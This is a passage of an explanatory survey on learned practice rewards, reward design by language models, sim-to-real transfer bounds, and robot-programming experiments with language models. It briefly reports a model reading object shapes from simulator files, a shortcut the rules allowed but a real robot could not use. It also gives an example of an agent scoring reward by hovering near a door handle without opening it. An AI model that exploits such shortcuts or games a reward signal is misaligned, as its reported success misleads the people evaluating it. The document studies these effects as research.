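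Even the correct ratio adjusts only for the actions in the old match, not for the new situations that the practiced policy would get into, so the estimate becomes less reliable the more practice changes the policy. Rajendran and colleagues used the next match in their corridor test. In Pong and Pac-Man, they used the previous match because the agent updates its policy many times within each practice episode and can't play a match after every update.

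### What the corridor agent learned to practice

The corridor has eight cells, with trash at the left end and a bin at the right. The agent starts at the left carrying trash and earns +1 in a match when it reaches the bin. If it then walks back to the left end, it picks up more trash automatically and can deliver again. Before every match, it practiced in the same corridor for three episodes of 45–50 steps each. It soon learned to make one delivery per match, and after about 100 matches it began to make two.

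To find out what a good practice reward looks like at a given point in training, Rajendran and colleagues froze the policy and updated η until it settled. When they froze the policy at the first match, the reward was high toward the right end of the corridor and low toward the left, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. This reward makes sense early on, when the agent still has to learn to walk to the bin.

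With the policy frozen at match 200, the agent got the highest reward for being at the left end without trash. The agent starts with trash, so it can get this reward only by making a delivery and walking back. New trash appears on the next step, so the agent has to make another round trip to get the reward again. By this stage the agent could reliably make the first delivery, and it needed to learn to return for more.

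A good practice reward therefore depends on what the learner can already do. At the first match, rewarding the walk back is pointless because the agent rarely reaches the bin. By match 200, more reward for walking right would change little, as with the agent at θ = 5. A fixed reward has to be a compromise between the two stages. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a thesis, applies the same idea to teaching, with an expert who adjusts the reward to the learner's current policy. It also develops a version in which the agent designs its own reward.

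The corridor test is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of it. In an ordinary run, η does not have time to settle, so the frozen rewards show the direction in which practice was heading, not exactly what the agent practiced on. Every corridor agent also practiced, so the test can't show how much practice helped. The Pong and Pac-Man experiments do include agents that skipped practice.

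### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

The algorithm looks only one step ahead, which matters most when the benefits of practice come much later. For example, an unfamiliar object may be worth trying even if it turns out to be bad, because the agent can then avoid it for the rest of its life. The algorithm counts only the bad result.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a reward network on whole lifetimes instead. Each lifetime began with a new, random policy that learned only from the network's rewards. The network received the lifetime's full history so far, including match rewards, and they trained it to maximize the total match reward over the lifetime. Calculating the meta-gradient through thousands of policy updates would take too much compute, so they cut it off after a fixed number of updates and used another network to estimate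 the return from the rest of the lifetime.

In one test, the agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to find and revisit a hidden goal, which moved only between lifetimes. The learned reward led the agent to explore new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there. A standard bonus for visiting rarely visited places also got agents to explore, but it kept distracting them after they had found the goal. In another test, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's usual behavior, which made the agent less committed to that behavior and helped it adapt quickly.

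Zheng and colleagues also tested the learned reward on different learners. They had trained the reward network with one type of learner, but its rewards also worked for Q-learners and for agents whose left and right actions were swapped, along with up and down. They compared this with two methods that pass on a policy instead of a reward. One of these methods learned faster than the reward-trained agents under normal conditions, but both did poorly once the directions were swapped. The learned reward works better after the switch because it depends on what happens to the agent, not on which action caused it. This could be useful for the office robot, whose builders might replace its arm but still want it to practice the same things.

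The environments were small grid worlds, and the reward network needed many lifetimes of training on similar tasks. The method moves the work of learning a practice reward from the current agent to earlier ones.

### Treating the learner as a black box

A meta-gradient requires the trainer to differentiate through the learner's updates, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible if part of the learner can't be differentiated. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids this by treating the reward network as an agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives the learner, and its own reward is how well the learner does. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then improve the network without any information about how the learner works, but the signal is noisier because the network has to learn by trial and error what a meta-gradient would calculate.

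Experiments tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. New agents trained for only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. With the match's sparse reward, they made little or no progress. They did better with a hand-designed shaped reward, and better still with the learned one, even though the reward network received only sparse rewards at this stage. The learned reward worked equally well on goal positions not used in its training.

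It worked much less well on new types of task. After training on ten types, it still helped agents improve on five others, but their success rates were considerably lower. The reward network also needed hand-designed rewards during its own training, so the designer still has to shape rewards once, for the training tasks, but not again for similar tasks later.

Another way to avoid the gradient is to try many rewards and keep the best, using a smarter search than Singh and colleagues did. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that train in one environment and must perform in others. The method is a form of bilevel optimization, in which an outer search over training settings scores each setting by the result of an inner training run.

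The agent practices in a simulator with normal physics, on the normal reward plus a weighted sum of its observations and actions. The outer search proposes 60 sets of weights at a time. For each set, an agent trains for 81,920 steps and then plays 100 episodes in 25 validation environments where friction, mass or gravity differs. These environments return only a score, which the search uses to propose the next 60 sets. The agents trained on those sets start from the best agent of the previous 60.

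Usaratniwart and colleagues then tested the final agents in 100 new environments against agents trained only in the normal simulator and agents trained in all 26 environments, an approach called domain randomization.

| Simulated body | Normal simulator only | All 26 environments | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
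| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The evolved reward beat normal training on all four bodies and roughly matched domain randomization, which had much more information. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward. Each generation keeps the best of 60 trained agents, which would usually be well above average even if all 60 had trained on the same reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues point this out and say that a run with the reward left unchanged would settle the question. They also found that noise in the ranking of candidates kept the search from fully converging.

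None of these learned rewards comes with a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies many such methods and notes that one of them, which tunes the weight of a shaping bonus to raise the true reward, has no theorem showing that it preserves the best policy. This may not harm a limited learner, since the best reward for practice is often meant to change which policy is best. But without a guarantee, only results in the match can show whether a learned reward is any good.

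### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to search for reward functions. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced that year, gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes reward functions as short programs, 16 at a time by default. An agent trains on each one, and the model then uses a summary of the training statistics to revise the most promising programs. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

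The language model's general knowledge lets it suggest that a robot learning to open a door should first move its hand toward the handle, whereas a reward network with random weights has to learn this from match results. People can also read and correct the reward program. However, Eureka still needs match results to choose between the programs it generates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's feedback relies on a fitness function, so someone must already have defined success.

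Training takes the most computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that each request to the language model leads to thousands of policy updates. In its own method, the model rewrites the robot's control program after a single attempt at the task. This takes much less computation but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

Several of Eureka's successors are designed to get more out of each training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Li and colleagues that produces a quarter of each batch of rewards by inserting part of one earlier reward into another, without calling the language model. LaRes trains all its agents on one shared pool of experience by recalculating the rewards under each candidate program. ROSKA was designed in response to Eureka's practice of training every policy from scratch.

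That objection matters especially for practice, because Eureka searches for one reward that works for a whole training run. It isn't designed to find one reward for beginners and another for agents that can already make one delivery. A system that carries a partly trained policy from one reward to the next could find both.

Other successors improve the feedback. Eureka's language model receives only numbers, such as the average and maximum of each part of the reward. *RDA* (2026) also analyzes images of the agent's behavior to work out which part of the task went wrong. An agent that earns points by hovering near a door handle could have good reward statistics, but the images would show that the door is still closed. The survey of iterative reward design also describes a system for a racing agent that searches using judgments about behavior instead of a fitness function, and trains only the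 candidates that best fit earlier preferences.

### Cost, noise and the need for a match signal

The methods differ enormously in how much training they need before they can change the reward once.

| Method | Training behind one change to the reward | Match information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Practice-match algorithm (Rajendran and colleagues) | One practice update | Actions and rewards from one match |
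| Lifetime rewards (Zheng and colleagues, 2020) | A fixed number of policy updates | Match rewards over many lifetimes |
| Black-box learning (Pappalardo and colleagues) | 30 training runs of 4,000 steps | Shaped rewards at first, sparse rewards later |
| Evolutionary search (Usaratniwart and colleagues) | 60 training runs of 81,920 steps | A score for each episode |
| Eureka | 16 full training runs | A fitness score, plus the environment's code |

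The updates that need the least compute are also the least informative, because a single match is a noisy test of a small change in policy. Usaratniwart and colleagues used an evolutionary search that averages results over 100 episodes for each candidate, and they still found the rankings noisy. The full search takes 100 generations, with about 490 million training steps and 600,000 validation episodes. The agent trained in the normal simulator alone takes 30 million training steps.

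Running that many episodes is practical in a simulator, but each match takes the office robot one working day, so 600,000 matches would take more than 1,600 years. The practice-match algorithm could adjust the robot's practice reward every evening, but it would learn nothing from a day when the robot emptied no bins. The builders could instead learn a reward in a simulated office and give it to the real robot, as long as the simulated bins are enough like the real ones.

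## Is practice worth more than extra matches?

Practice in idle time is worthwhile if it helps the agent at all, but when practice replaces matches, it has to teach the agent more than those matches would. Rajendran and colleagues measured both cases in Pong and Pac-Man, using their practice-match algorithm to learn the practice reward.

### A wall and an empty maze

Pong simulates table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down and scores a point when the other misses the ball. The first to reach 20 points wins. The ball's speed and angle after a hit depend on where it strikes the paddle, so a good player can aim away from the opponent. The opponent here is a program built into the game.

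After every match, the agent practiced for 3,000 time steps against a wall instead of an opponent. The ball always left the wall at the angle it arrived, without the changes of speed that a paddle causes. The agent could learn to track and return the ball this way, but not to handle a real opponent's varied shots or aim its own.

In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze and earns points by eating pellets while it avoids ghosts. Two special pellets let it briefly eat the ghosts for a bonus. A match ends when the agent has eaten every pellet, when a ghost catches it, or after 200 steps. The agent then practiced for three episodes of 100 steps in the same maze without ghosts. This can teach it efficient routes to the pellets, but not when to abandon a route because a ghost is coming.

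### The four agents

All four agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that estimates the return from each state and learns from the difference between the actual result and that estimate. The agents differed only in whether they practiced and with what reward.

| Agent | Reward during practice | What a comparison with the learned reward tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only | No practice | Whether practice on a learned reward helps |
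| Learned reward | From a network that the algorithm adjusts to improve match results | – |
| Fixed random reward | From a network that keeps its random starting weights | Whether adjusting the reward matters |
| Reward prediction | From a network that learns to predict the match reward | Whether imitating the match reward works as well |

The agent with the random reward gets the same amount of practice as the agent with the learned one. If extra experience of moving balls and mazes alone explained the benefit of practice, both agents should benefit. But a random reward is an easy baseline to beat, since it might encourage something useless, such as keeping the paddle in a corner. In Pong, an agent with a hand-written reward of one point for every ball it returned would have been a stronger baseline, but Rajendran and colleagues did not include one.

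Reward prediction suits Pac-Man better than Pong. The match reward is the change in score, limited to the range from −1 to 1. In Pac-Man, a network that predicts this reward should reward eating pellets, which is what the agent should practice in an empty maze. In Pong practice, the wall never misses, so the agent can't score, and the most useful signal the network could provide is a penalty for missing the ball. The network also learns only from matches, so its predictions may be poor when the agent first faces a wall.

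### Results per match and per step

Rajendran and colleagues ran each agent 10 times with different random seeds. They plotted the average reward over the last 100 training episodes, first against the number of matches and then against the total number of steps in matches and practice. They published the results as curves without a table of scores, so the direction of each difference reported below is clearer than its size.

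| Learned reward compared with | Pong | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only, for the same number of matches | Learned faster | Learned faster |
| Matches only, for the same total steps | Learned faster | Did not beat extra matches |
| Fixed random reward | Much better | Much better |
| Reward prediction | Better | Much slower at first, slightly better at the end |

Comparing the agents by total steps shows whether practice is worth more than extra matches, because the matches-only agent plays matches during the steps the other agent spends practicing. In Pong, practice at the wall helped more than the matches it replaced, which Rajendran and colleagues found surprising. Practice in the empty maze did not help more than extra matches in Pac-Man.

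Practice had to be very effective to be worth more than extra matches. The agent practiced for 300 steps per Pac-Man match, and each match lasted at most 200 steps, so by the break-even formula 1 + P/L, practice had to cut the number of matches needed by a factor of at least 2.5. If ghosts catch the agent after 100 steps on average, the factor rises to 4. Halving the number of matches would not be enough here, though it would be excellent for an agent that could practice in idle time.

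Rajendran and colleagues don't give the length of a Pong match. If matches last 3,000 steps, the practicing agent would need to reach a given score in fewer than half as many matches as an agent that doesn't practice for practice to be worth more than extra matches. If they last 1,500 steps, it would need to do so in fewer than a third as many.

Averaging scores over 100 matches also puts practice at a slight disadvantage. In Pac-Man, 100 full-length matches cover 20,000 steps for the matches-only agent but 50,000 for an agent that also practices. While scores are rising, an average over a longer period lags further behind the agent's current ability. This can't explain the win in Pong, but it may make the Pac-Man result look a little worse than it was.

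### Was it the wall?

Rajendran and colleagues hypothesize that learning to return the ball is easier for the agent against a wall than against an opponent. This is plausible, because the wall returns every ball the agent hits at a predictable angle, but they did not test it. They could have done so by counting how many balls the agent hit per thousand steps in each environment, or by comparing how well it returned an opponent's shots before and after practice at the wall.

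The learned reward may account for some of the practicing agent's advantage. That agent had both a wall and a learned reward, while the matches-only agent had neither. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2018 that a learned reward can help an agent that only plays, with gains on most of the tasks they tested. A fifth agent that used its practice time for extra matches, but learned from a reward of this kind while playing them, would have separated the effect of practice from that of the learned reward.

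The practicing agent also got more use out of each match. A standard A2C agent learns from each batch of experience once and then discards it. The practicing agent kept samples from earlier matches in a buffer and reused them after each practice update to adjust its practice reward. The Pong buffer held 12,000 samples, and the agent drew 1,000 at a time. The Pac-Man buffer held 4,000, at least 20 matches' worth. Reusing match data could account for part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the reward-prediction agent also learned from match data a second time and did worse in Pong.

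Tuning gave a smaller advantage. All the agents used the default A2C settings for their policies, but Rajendran and colleagues searched for good buffer and batch sizes for the learned reward. The wall probably helped, since returning a predictable ball is a simpler version of a skill the match requires, but it is unknown how much of the win came from it.

### Were the missing ghosts to blame?

In Pac-Man, the right move often depends on where the ghosts are. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that even the best possible practice without ghosts may therefore be no substitute for more matches.

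An earlier experiment partly supports them. Narvekar, Sinapov and colleagues (2016), in *Source Task Creation for Curriculum Learning*, trained an agent on Ms. Pac-Man, a similar game with four ghosts. Whenever a ghost caught the agent, they rewound the game by 50 steps and had the agent practice from that point for five episodes before returning to normal play. Over 20 trials, it learned much faster than an agent that started each game from the beginning, even counting the steps spent on practice. So practice can be worth more than extra matches in this kind of game, at least when the practice includes ghosts and focuses on the moments when they are most dangerous.

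But the two experiments differ in more than the ghosts. Narvekar and colleagues' agent learned from a short list of hand-designed features, such as what was near it in the maze, while the later agent had to learn from images. Their agent also kept the game's normal reward during practice, so it didn't have to work out what to practice. They did not try the same drill without ghosts, which would have tested the effect of the ghosts directly.

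They also had an agent practice for five episodes in an easier maze and play 20 in a harder one. It did better than an agent that played all 25 in the harder maze. This comparison counted episodes, not steps, so it is weaker evidence that practice helps more than the same amount of play.

Svetlik, Leonetti and colleagues (2017) later varied the ghosts in *Automatic Curriculum Graph Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave a program 20 simpler versions of Ms. Pac-Man, with different mazes and different numbers of pills, power pills and ghosts, and the program chose nine of them as a curriculum. Agents that followed this curriculum outperformed agents that began with the full game and agents that followed the best of several hand-designed curricula. Because the tasks differed in several ways at once, the result can't show how much less useful practice is without ghosts.

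The practice schedule could also explain the Pac-Man result. Rajendran and colleagues' agent practiced for 300 steps after every match until the end of training. It therefore spent at least 60% of its steps in a maze without ghosts, even after it had learned its way around. Svetlik and colleagues, by contrast, ended each practice task when the agent reached a set standard, which in Ms. Pac-Man was a quarter of the maximum reward.

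In two simpler games, a task ended once the agent's reward had stopped changing for 10 games in a row. One of these games was Block Dude, a puzzle in which the agent stacks blocks to climb over obstacles. With the curriculum, the agent found the best policy for the hardest level after about 13,500 steps, including practice. That was about 24% fewer than the 17,750 steps it needed without the curriculum.

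Practice without ghosts may have helped the Pac-Man agent early in training but wasted time later. An easy test would be to stop this practice after the first few hundred matches. If the agent then did better than one trained on extra matches instead, that would mean the practice is useful but the original agent did too much of it.

### Copying the match reward

Reward prediction did very well in Pac-Man, which complicates the choice of a practice reward more than any other result. It is a simpler method, and it gave much faster progress at first. This is probably because a network can learn from a few matches that pellets are good, while the learned reward starts out random and improves through many small, noisy updates.

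Rajendran and colleagues conjecture that their method finished slightly ahead because it can change the practice reward as the agent improves and because it accounts for how practice affects the match policy. In their corridor test, the best practice reward did change as the agent improved. They didn't examine the rewards learned in Pac-Man, so there is no evidence that the same happened there. They also reduced the step size for the practice reward from 0.0007 to zero over training, so the reward could adapt least toward the end.

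The learned reward may instead have finished ahead because it let practice change the policy less. If a practice reward is the same everywhere, A2C soon learns to predict it, and practice then barely changes the policy. The learned reward could have moved toward this constant once practice without ghosts stopped helping. A network that predicts the match reward would keep rewarding pellets, so the agent might learn careless routes in practice and use them in matches. The agent's input includes a flag that distinguishes practice from matches, so it could learn to act differently in each, but nothing forces it to.

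The final difference was small, and Rajendran and colleagues report standard errors but no significance test. A trainer who can run only a few matches would be better off with reward prediction in a game like Pac-Man. Starting the learned reward from a network that already predicts match rewards, then adjusting it, might work better still, but Rajendran and colleagues did not try this combination.

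### What the experiments leave out

Each game has only one practice environment, so the results don't show how the value of practice changes as it becomes more like the match. Rajendran and colleagues say they don't know how much their method depends on this similarity. To test this, they could have added ghosts to the practice maze one at a time, or replaced the wall with a weak opponent. They also kept the amount of practice per match fixed, although the break-even point depends directly on that amount.

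The games are small, and A2C was the only learning algorithm they used in them. They call both Atari games but built them from open-source reimplementations, so their scores aren't comparable with published Atari results. Their Pac-Man agent sees a grayscale image of just 42 by 75 pixels.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment or a direct follow-up, so the evidence that practice on a learned reward can beat extra matches comes from 10 runs per agent in one game. Later researchers have mostly cited the work to explain how their own differs. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, note that it alternates practice with matches, whereas their agent does all its practice first. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, also put practice first, and object that a practice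 reward trained on match results ties exploration to a single task. They mistakenly describe the Pong agent as practicing against itself. Pappalardo and colleagues list the work among earlier methods for learning rewards, but their robot-arm experiments have no separate practice environment and so don't compare practice with extra matches.

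## How similar must practice be to the match?

The Pong and Pac-Man experiments did not answer this question, but a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, often called the simulation lemma, gives a general answer. It bounds how much a policy's return can change when the reward and the environment change slightly.

### A bound on the loss

One fixed policy runs in two environments, practice and match. They have the same states and actions, and their rewards are between 0 and 1. The reward gap ε_r is the largest difference between the two rewards for any state and action. The transition gap ε_P is the largest total variation between the two environments, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event on the next step. If a robot's gripper slips 3% of the time in practice and 4% of the time in the match, and nothing else differs, ε_P is 0.01.

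Let V_p(s) be the policy's expected return from state s in practice, and V_m(s) its expected return from s in the match. Each equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state, s′. The difference between them therefore has three parts:

V_p(s) − V_m(s) = (r_p − r_m) + γ(E_p[V_p(s′)] − E_m[V_p(s′)]) + γE_m[V_p(s′) − V_m(s′)].

Here r_p and r_m are the expected next rewards, while E_p and E_m are averages over the next state in practice and in the match. The reward difference is at most ε_r. The middle part is at most γε_P/(1−γ), because every return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ) and the two environments place at most ε_P of the probability differently. If D is the largest difference in return from any state, the last part is at most γD. So

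D ≤ ε_r + γε_P/(1−γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives

D ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γε_P/(1−γ)².

Suppose the reward any policy earns in practice differs by at most D from what it earns in the match. Then the best practice policy earns at most 2D less in the match than the best match policy does. The best match policy would earn at most D less in practice than in the match. The best practice policy earns at least as much in practice, and it loses at most another D when it moves to the match.

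With both gaps at 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible return | 10 | 100 |
| Contribution of the reward gap | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contribution of the transition gap | 0.9 | 99 |
| Most that one policy's return can change | 1.0 | 100 |
| Most that the best practice policy can lose | 2.0 | 200 |

With γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees that the policy that is best on the practice task keeps most of the possible return. With γ = 0.99, the bound is still true but doesn't rule out any possible loss, because all returns lie between 0 and 100 and the bound is no lower than 100.

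### Why transfer can still be good

The bound grows so quickly because 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Over 100 steps, a 1% chance per step of a different outcome produces about one different outcome on average, and in the worst case the agent then loses all its later reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step in practice, but in the match a trapdoor ends the episode with probability 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.9, its return falls from 10 to about 9.2. With γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 to about 50.

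Even then, the agent may have lost nothing by practicing. If the trapdoor opens at random wherever the agent goes, the best match policy also gets about 50.

Total variation also ignores how different two outcomes are. In a mountain car problem with no randomness, a motor that is 1% stronger sends the car to a slightly different position after every push, so the two outcomes never coincide and ε_P is 1, its maximum. A motor twice as strong would give the same value. But a policy that responds to the car's current speed could probably cope with the extra 1%. The bound also uses the largest gap anywhere, even if it occurs in a situation the agent never meets. And it applies to a fixed policy, whereas many agents keep learning in the match and can recover from a poor start.

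The bound can also be too optimistic for a real agent. If practice and match differ only in their starting situations, both gaps are zero, and the best practice policy is also the best match policy. But this assumes a policy that is best from every state, including states that never come up in practice, and a trained agent may not have learned what to do in those states.

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this case. An agent moved through four connected rooms toward a goal it could see on a map. During practice, the goal was always in the upper-left room. In the match, it could also be in the lower-right room. The rules and the reward stayed the same, yet an agent that continued training from its practice network did 32% worse than one trained from scratch. The practiced agent started well because it had already learned half the task,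 but then it stopped improving. Deng and colleagues suggest that it kept using its old routes when the goal was in the new room, and that unlearning them damaged what it had learned about the old one.

### What can carry over

The practiced policy did contain useful knowledge, and Deng and colleagues found a better way to use it. An agent can take its whole policy into the match or only part of what it learned. It might keep routines, such as a grasp, or the internal representations its network uses to distinguish situations. It might also keep exploration habits that lead it to useful places while it learns a new policy.

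In their method, a new agent learns the match while the old policy sometimes chooses its actions. The old policy does so only in states that resemble those it practiced in. To measure this, the method uses the raw score that the old network gives each action before converting the scores into probabilities. In its simplest form, familiarity is

log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + e^f₃ + …),

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the raw scores. Deng and colleagues show that training tends to raise this quantity in the states an agent visits, at least once its policy is close to its final form. They set the threshold at the median familiarity of the old policy's own practice states, and reduced its influence to zero by the middle of training.

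The new agent did 46% better than one trained from scratch, but only 6% better when the old policy gave advice in every state. So the same practice could help a lot, help a little or do harm, depending on what the agent took from it.

A state can look familiar without being identical to one from practice. In another test, the old policy had practiced without doors, and the new agent had to find a key and unlock a door. States looked more familiar after the agent had the key than before, even though the door was present in both. With the key in hand, the remaining task was ordinary navigation again, so the old policy's advice was useful.

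In the cooking game Overcooked, when both the recipes and the kitchen layout changed, almost every match state fell below the median threshold. The old policy would have given hardly any advice, so Deng and colleagues had to lower the threshold to the 20th percentile. Their method also needs examples of unfamiliar states while the old policy trains. They took these from random play in the match, but report that randomly generated states worked about as well.

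### Practicing with other rewards

The room experiment changed the starting situations but kept the reward the same. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward that an agent learns from during practice. They used eight tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, including walking, running, crawling and climbing stairs. Each agent practiced one task for 1 million steps and then trained on another for 500,000.

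One group of agents learned only from the practice task's reward. The other group also calculated what each movement would have earned under the other tasks' rewards, and learned from those too. An extra input to the network indicated which reward it was learning from. Both groups practiced in the same scenes and chose their movements to do well at the practice task, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rewards they learned from.

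Learning from several rewards improved later training in 74% of the 54 pairs of tasks. The average gain was 5%, but the effects ranged from −12% to +25%. This is a modest benefit, given that the agents had already learned from the match reward during practice. However, they had learned about that reward only from movements made for another purpose, and a robot that is trying to walk gets little experience of crawling well.

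These figures measure the benefit of several practice rewards over one, not the benefit of practice over no practice, so a pair with −12% could still have gained from practice overall. The figures also do not show how much a given difference between the practice and match rewards lowers match performance, because the scenes changed too. The walking task has an empty floor, while the pole task has obstacles that the robot's inputs do not include.

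Extra rewards may help more when they are less similar to the match reward. In a related test, Nauman and colleagues removed one extra reward at a time while the agent learned a single task. Across 48 combinations of task and extra reward, the contribution ranged from −5% to +10%, and rewards less correlated with the task's own reward tended to contribute more (a correlation of −0.41). A reward that almost duplicates the match reward probably adds little information. But the relationship is loose, and all the rewards were for moving the same body, so the result doesn't show that any unrelated reward would help.

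The extra rewards may work by improving the network's internal representations. They clearly helped a network with 2.5 million parameters, which had more room to represent several tasks, but did not help one with 0.3 million. In a test with a simulated dog, Nauman and colleagues also separated the effect of extra rewards from that of extra experience. Agents that learned from either several rewards or movements recorded during three other tasks did better than an agent with neither, and an agent with both did best.

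### Routines and distance from practice

Routines are easier to trace when the policy is a program that people can read. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write robot-control programs, run them, and revise them after failures. The models saved what they learned in a library of code and written notes, which they could use on later tasks, and their weights never changed. The tests covered 330 tasks in two physics simulators and five on a real robot.

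When time ran out on a task, Wang and colleagues froze the program and passed it to a separate judge. The judge ran it from ten starting positions the model had never seen and ignored any success the program reported. The separation was imperfect. For example, Claude Opus 5 read the shapes of objects from the simulator's files in most of its runs on RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks. The rules allowed this, but a physical robot could not do it.

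A high score could still come from making many attempts and keeping a lucky one. To control for this within the same total time, Wang and colleagues gave each model three fresh attempts, each with a third of the time, and kept the program that did best on a separate set of starting positions. They compared this with one long session, with and without a library. The RoboLab results show why both comparisons are needed.

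| Model | Best of three short attempts | One long session, no library | One long session with its library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Opus gained 4.8 points from working longer and another 6.1 from its library. Kimi-k3 typically needed 88 minutes for its first success, so its 40-minute attempts were nearly useless. GPT-5.6-sol typically succeeded within 21 minutes and did slightly better with three short attempts. Its own library, which contained mostly recipes for locating objects and few checks on whether a grasp had worked, lowered its score. With Opus's library, GPT-5.6-sol reached 60.6%.

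The budgets are equal only for the current task. The comparison doesn't count the many earlier sessions whose results are in the library, so this is transfer in the weak sense that Narvekar and colleagues defined.

Opus's programs did worse as the test tasks became less like the practice tasks. As a rough benchmark, the last column below shows Opus's average score when it practiced directly on the same groups of tasks, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results.

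| Test | Success | Success after direct practice |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced tasks, new starting positions | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Practiced tasks, changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 95% |
| New tasks, same simulator | 33.3% | 93% |
| New tasks, new simulator | 28.7% | 68% |

Success falls at every step, but part of the fall from 87.8% to 28.7% is due to harder tasks. All the tasks in the new simulator come from RoboLab, where Opus scored only 68% even with direct practice. Compared with direct practice, it scored about 39 points lower in the new simulator and about 60 points lower on new tasks in the old one. Changing the simulator may therefore have mattered less than changing the task.

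The preparation also differed. For changed scenes and hardware faults, the judge ran the old programs unchanged. For new tasks, Opus first explored the new scenes with its old library, without instructions or feedback from the judge, then received the instruction and wrote a new program. The scores of 33.3% and 28.7% therefore measure what a library contributes to a new program, and the missing feedback probably accounts for part of the drop. Comparing these scores with those of an agent that explored the same scenes with an empty library would show how much the earlier practice contributed.

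Alongside these four scores, Wang and colleagues list 35.6% for Opus on the real robot. Opus started there with an empty library and practiced the same five tasks on the robot itself, so the score does not measure transfer.

Some new tasks were easy because control code in the library, such as grasping routines, carried over between simulators, but solutions to particular tasks did not. On one early task, a bowl was wider than the gripper, so Opus wrote a routine for pinching it by the rim. Opus used that routine in 66 later programs.

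In another test, Wang and colleagues saved a general program at four points during exploration. Opus had written it without knowing its future tasks. On twelve scenes that Opus had not explored, success rose from 5.8% with the first version to 22.5% with the last. Success averaged 52% on tasks that needed only routines that had already worked elsewhere, but 1% on tasks that needed a routine with no earlier success, such as taking an object out of a container. This is a single run, but the difference is large. Success seems to have depended less on whether a new scene looked like an old one than on whether it needed the same routines.

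What counts as similar also depends on the type of policy. Wang and colleagues compared Opus's programs with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Opus had trained this network on recordings of its own programs running. When the researchers moved the main camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, because the code converts pixels into positions using the camera's old location. The network still succeeded 69% of the time. But under seven other faults, such as a miscalibrated arm or worn gripper pads, the programs averaged 90%. They locate the object again before each movement, so they can correct many errors. The simulation lemma doesn't account for this kind of correction.

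### Ten successes in a row

Even when the task stayed the same, practice on the real robot predicted test scores poorly. The robot had two arms, and nobody reset the scene between attempts, so the language model also had to write a program to do that. On four of the five tasks, practice ended after ten consecutive successes or after 12 hours. A person then arranged ten new scenes to test the program, which could no longer change. Six practice runs reached ten consecutive successes.

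| Model and task | Successes in practice | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, pushing a T-shaped block onto its outline | 26 of 29 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, putting a banana in a bowl | 13 of 14 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, putting a banana in a bowl | 10 of 10 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standing a cup upright | 14 of 19 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, spelling a word with letter blocks | 11 of 18 | 40% |
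| Claude Opus 5, standing a cup upright | 68 of 105 | 40% |

Luck can't explain scores as low as 40%, because a program that succeeds 40% of the time has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The practice scenes were easier because the robot's own resets rarely produced hard starting positions.

In the spelling task, Fable's reset never left a needed letter more than 0.48 m from an arm, and never left more than one block in the middle of the table. In the test, two scenes had a letter farther away than that, and eight had blocks in the middle. Fable's program limited its reach to 0.49 m, although tilting the gripper would have extended it to 0.56 m. This mistake never showed up in practice, and the program failed both scenes with distant letters.

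The cup task had a similar problem. Fable's reset always left the cup's opening facing an arm, which suited its only method, pinching the rim through the opening. Once, a dropped cup landed facing away from both arms. Fable moved on without solving that position and finished practice with 7.7 of its 12 hours unused. Opus knocked a cup off the table in its third hour, then made its next 169 attempts, including the ten successes in a row, with only two cups.

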